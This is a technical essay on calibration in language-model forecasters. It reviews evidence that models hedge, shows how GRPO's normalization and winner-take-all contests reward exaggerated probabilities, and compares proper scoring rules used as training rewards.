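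In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that models hedge. They built a forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater, and they write that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", as when a model reports 0.6 but the true probability is 0.85. Their system combines ten forecasts of each event and then multiplies the combined log odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 0.60 into 0.67 and 0.75 into 0.87.

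On one set of questions, the correction lowered the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the multiplier from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own results, so the gain is good evidence that the averages were too moderate.

It is weaker evidence about the individual forecasts. Suppose two runs of a model start from even odds and each finds a different, independent clue that makes an event three times as likely as not. Each run honestly reports 0.75, so the average is 0.75. But the two clues together imply odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. An average of honest forecasts can therefore be too moderate. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, showed a similar pattern. The multiplier that most improved their median forecasts was 1.72.

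Alur and colleagues also present two pieces of model reasoning as examples of hedging. In the first, the model estimated that an index of corporate bonds rises in about 61% of months, and gave a 0.60 chance that it would rise in the next one. A 0.60 forecast isn't bad just because the index then rose. In the second, the model lowered the chance that a swimming record would survive from 98% to 97%, to "hedge" against unlikely events. This was deliberate caution, but it was meant to account for particular small risks, such as a time trial in the Paris pool that week or an update to the Wikipedia page. The reasoning contained no mention of a payment or score that varied with the outcome.

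The same correction can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds of another set of averaged forecasts by √3, and their Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts also became less coherent, as the squared error on a test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 rose by 61%.

It is safer to estimate the multiplier from a system's own record, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does. The paper's system can also adjust separately for each source of questions. The paper may overestimate the benefit, because the data used to fit the correction can still include forecasts made on other dates for the same question.

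Alur and colleagues suspect, but don't test, that the caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers guide a model's training. The 2024 census results suggest the opposite, at least for multiple-choice answers, because further training made those answers more extreme.

### Reacting too little to evidence

A model could also be too moderate because it is conservative, meaning that it updates its beliefs too little, as people often do. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) proposes testing this by showing a model a news item and comparing the change in its forecast with the change in human forecasts. A model that matches the human forecasters could still update too little, because they may do so themselves.

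The size of an update can mislead even without a human benchmark. Suppose one model starts with a forecast of 0.9 and another with 0.2, and the event happens. The first could move up by at most 0.1 and the second by 0.8, so a smaller update may only reflect a better starting forecast. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) therefore recommends accounting for the starting forecast and measuring updates relative to the room left to move. It also found that updates look substantially larger when whoever prepares the evidence knows the outcome.

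An experiment in *AlphaBet* comes closer to measuring how much a model gets out of what it reads. GLM-4.5-Air and a version of it trained on forecasting both made predictions from the same saved articles, which the original model had found. The articles improved the original model's Brier score from 0.801 to 0.702, and the trained model's from 0.765 to 0.642. (This version of the score allows several outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.) The original model gained less, but it may have misread the articles rather than reacted too weakly to them.

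Either problem would require improving the reasoning rather than changing the payment rule. Qiu and co-authors take this approach in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026).

### Why moderate forecasts don't show risk aversion

A forecast of 0.6 is right if events given that forecast happen 60% of the time. Even when forecasts are demonstrably too moderate, the cause can't be identified from a calibration curve. Suppose a model starts from even odds and gives all evidence three quarters of its proper weight, measured in log odds. When the evidence supports 0.75, the model will report 0.695. A risk-averse reporter with square-root utility, paid by the quadratic rule, would report 0.694. When the evidence supports 0.90, the two reports are 0.839 and 0.834. No realistic set of forecasts would be large enough to distinguish underweighted evidence from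 risk aversion.

A risk-averse forecaster gives moderate probabilities to narrow the gap between its possible payments. When no payment is stated, the risk-aversion explanation also has to assume that the model acts as if some unmentioned score were at stake. An overconfident model could still be hedging, because its beliefs could be even more extreme than its forecasts. But conservatism, averaging and allowing for surprises all explain moderate forecasts without this assumption.

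### Why training on a score should reward honesty

Training that maximises the average reward is risk neutral, so a quadratic reward should favour honest reports. Let p be the probability of the event given everything the model can tell from the prompt. If the model's reports r vary from one answer to the next, its average loss relative to always reporting p is the average of (r − p)², which is zero only if every report equals p.

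Two common additions can change this. The first is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original model's reports are too moderate, the penalty can keep training from fully correcting them, and the result can look like hedging. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* omits the penalty because it trades forecast quality against similarity to the original model.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

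The second addition has a larger effect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, but in forecasting it also does so for the two outcomes of a single question.

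Suppose an event has a 0.75 chance of happening, and half of a group's answers are 0.74 and the other half are 0.76. The table shows how much the training favours 0.76 under the quadratic rule.

| Training signal for a report of 0.76 | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus group mean | +0.005 | −0.015 | 0 |
| The same, divided by the group's spread | +1 | −1 | +0.5 |

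Without the division, the larger penalty in the unlikely outcome exactly offsets the smaller gain in the likely one. The division makes the two equal in size, and because the gain occurs more often, the training favours the higher report.

For the general case, let the reports in a group be r + d, where the deviations d are small, average zero and have standard deviation s. If the event happens, a deviation changes the score by about 2(1 − r)d, and the scores in the group have a standard deviation of 2(1 − r)s. Dividing one by the other leaves d/s. If the event doesn't happen, the change is −2rd and the standard deviation is 2rs, which leaves −d/s. The average signal is

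p(d/s) − (1 − p)(d/s) = (2p − 1)(d/s).

The average signal no longer depends on the current report r. If p is above 0.5, the training favours higher reports however high they already are, so reports drift toward 1, and if p is below 0.5, they drift toward 0. Without the division, the average signal is 2(p − r)d, which is zero when r equals p.

The division in effect turns the quadratic rule into the rule without squares, which also has a slope of 2p − 1 and rewards exaggeration. Other smooth proper rules have the same problem, because the division keeps only the signs of the slopes that made honesty optimal.

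Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, identified this effect and tested it with the logarithmic score. They first trained a minimal program that chose among 99 probabilities for simulated events. After training with GRPO, it gave the highest available probability to every type of event with a true chance above 0.5, and the lowest to every type below 0.5. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table compares GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's spread, and with two other methods that also don't.

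| Training method | Calibration error, simulated events | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods were about equally good at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec found little distortion when a model's answers were spread evenly over the whole scale. The distortion grew as the answers bunched together, which tends to happen with training. Their calculations for the Brier score gave the same pattern, but they didn't train a model on that score.

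*AlphaBet* later did, using news events with two or more outcomes. Whether the reward was the Brier or the logarithmic score, the division made the forecasts steadily worse and too extreme, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same.

*AlphaBet* also describes the report that the training effectively targets. In a large group, the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of scores in that outcome. With two outcomes and closely bunched reports, this multiplies the true odds by the reported odds. If the event has a 0.75 chance and the model honestly reports 0.75, both odds are 3 to 1, so the target is 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. As the report approaches 0.9, the target moves closer to 1. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

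So an extreme forecast from a trained model may result from one line in the training code, rather than from risk seeking or even a belief that the event is nearly certain.

### Lottery payment as a training reward

Paying people by lottery makes honest reports optimal even when their attitudes to risk are unknown. Training doesn't have this problem, so a lottery is unnecessary there. Suppose the reward is 1 with a probability equal to the quadratic score, and 0 otherwise. The average reward for each report and outcome is then the score itself. Even after the group mean is subtracted, the average update is the same as if the model had received the score directly.

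The coin toss adds noise. If the event happens, reports of 0.74 and 0.76 differ by 0.01 in score, but the standard deviation of each coin toss is about 0.25. A developer would need to compare roughly 1,200 pairs of answers before the noise in the average difference fell to 0.01. Using the same random draw for both answers would cut this to about 100 pairs, and using the score itself as the reward would cut it to one.

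If the procedure also divides by the group's spread, the two kinds of reward are no longer equivalent. With lottery payment, most of the spread for closely bunched reports comes from the coin tosses rather than from differences between the reports. In a large group with separate tosses, reports of an event with a 0.75 chance would settle at about 0.94 instead of drifting to 1. Lottery payment would weaken the distortion, but removing the division eliminates it without adding noise.

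### Five proper rules compared

All strictly proper rules make the same report optimal, but they penalize errors differently, which can matter when training is limited. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, from August 2026, trained the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with each of five rules, leaving out the division. It used 7,076 news questions for training and 965 others for testing. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the forecast, treated as a vector. The two beta scores are variants of the Brier score: Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5.

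| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

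Lower scores are better for the Brier score and calibration error, and higher scores are better for the other two columns. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

Every reward improved the Brier score significantly. For comparison, a constant forecast of 28.5%, the overall frequency of "yes" in the test questions, would score about 0.204. The Brier reward produced the best Brier score and the logarithmic reward the best logarithmic score, but by small margins. The researchers trained only one model per rule in the main comparison, and when they repeated the training for these two rules, the small differences in overall performance depended on the run.

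Training with the Beta(8,8) rule barely reduced the calibration error, probably because the rule hardly distinguishes between reports far from 0.5. A model that reports 0.15 instead of 0.05 loses very little score, so training does little to correct it.

Training also lowered many of the forecast probabilities. This might have corrected a pull toward 0.5 in the original model, but most of the questions resolved to "no", so the model may just have learned this base rate.

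### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

For ordinary questions, developers usually reward a model for a correct answer and nothing else. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and its confidence q that the answer was correct. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

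c − (q − c)².

A model that gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports zero confidence in it scores exactly 0. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, reporting p as the confidence scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and report its actual chance.

With the logarithmic score, however, the combined reward can favor a deliberately wrong answer. An answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 + log(0.5), or about −0.19, on average, while a wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination avoids this problem for bounded proper scores, provided that the reward for correctness is large enough compared with the score.

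Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed. With a reward for correctness alone, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, which equals its share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed to be certain every time. With the joint reward, it got 62.1% right and its calibration error fell to 0.03.

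The improvement only partly carried over to six other sets of questions. The model trained with the joint reward had a calibration error of 0.21 on these, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded for correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model.

### Contests for the top score

A proper rule can still reward exaggeration if only the top scorer wins. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of questions about American politics that depend on a presidential election with two equally likely winners. A forecaster who wants to top the ranking has a better chance if they pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain than if they honestly allow for both results.

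Suppose ten forecasters answer 100 questions whose answers all depend on one election. Nine honestly report 0.5 every time and get an average quadratic score of 0.75. The tenth reports only 0s and 1s, as if one candidate were certain to win, and scores 1 on every question if that candidate wins and 0 if not. The tenth forecaster's expected score is only 0.5, but they have a 50% chance of coming first. The honest forecasters tie for first the other half of the time, so if a random draw breaks the tie, each has less than a 6% chance of winning.

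Contests and lottery payment both offer a single prize, but under lottery payment the chance of winning rises linearly with the score. In a contest, the chance jumps when a forecaster overtakes the others, so a gamble that lowers the forecaster's average score can raise the chance of winning. Subtracting the group mean from each score in training doesn't create this incentive to gamble, because an answer's reward still depends on the size of its score, not its rank.

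Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models use such strategies. But a developer who tests many models and keeps the one with the highest score may select an overconfident model that happened to be right about one important event. To make this less likely, they recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single election affects all the results.
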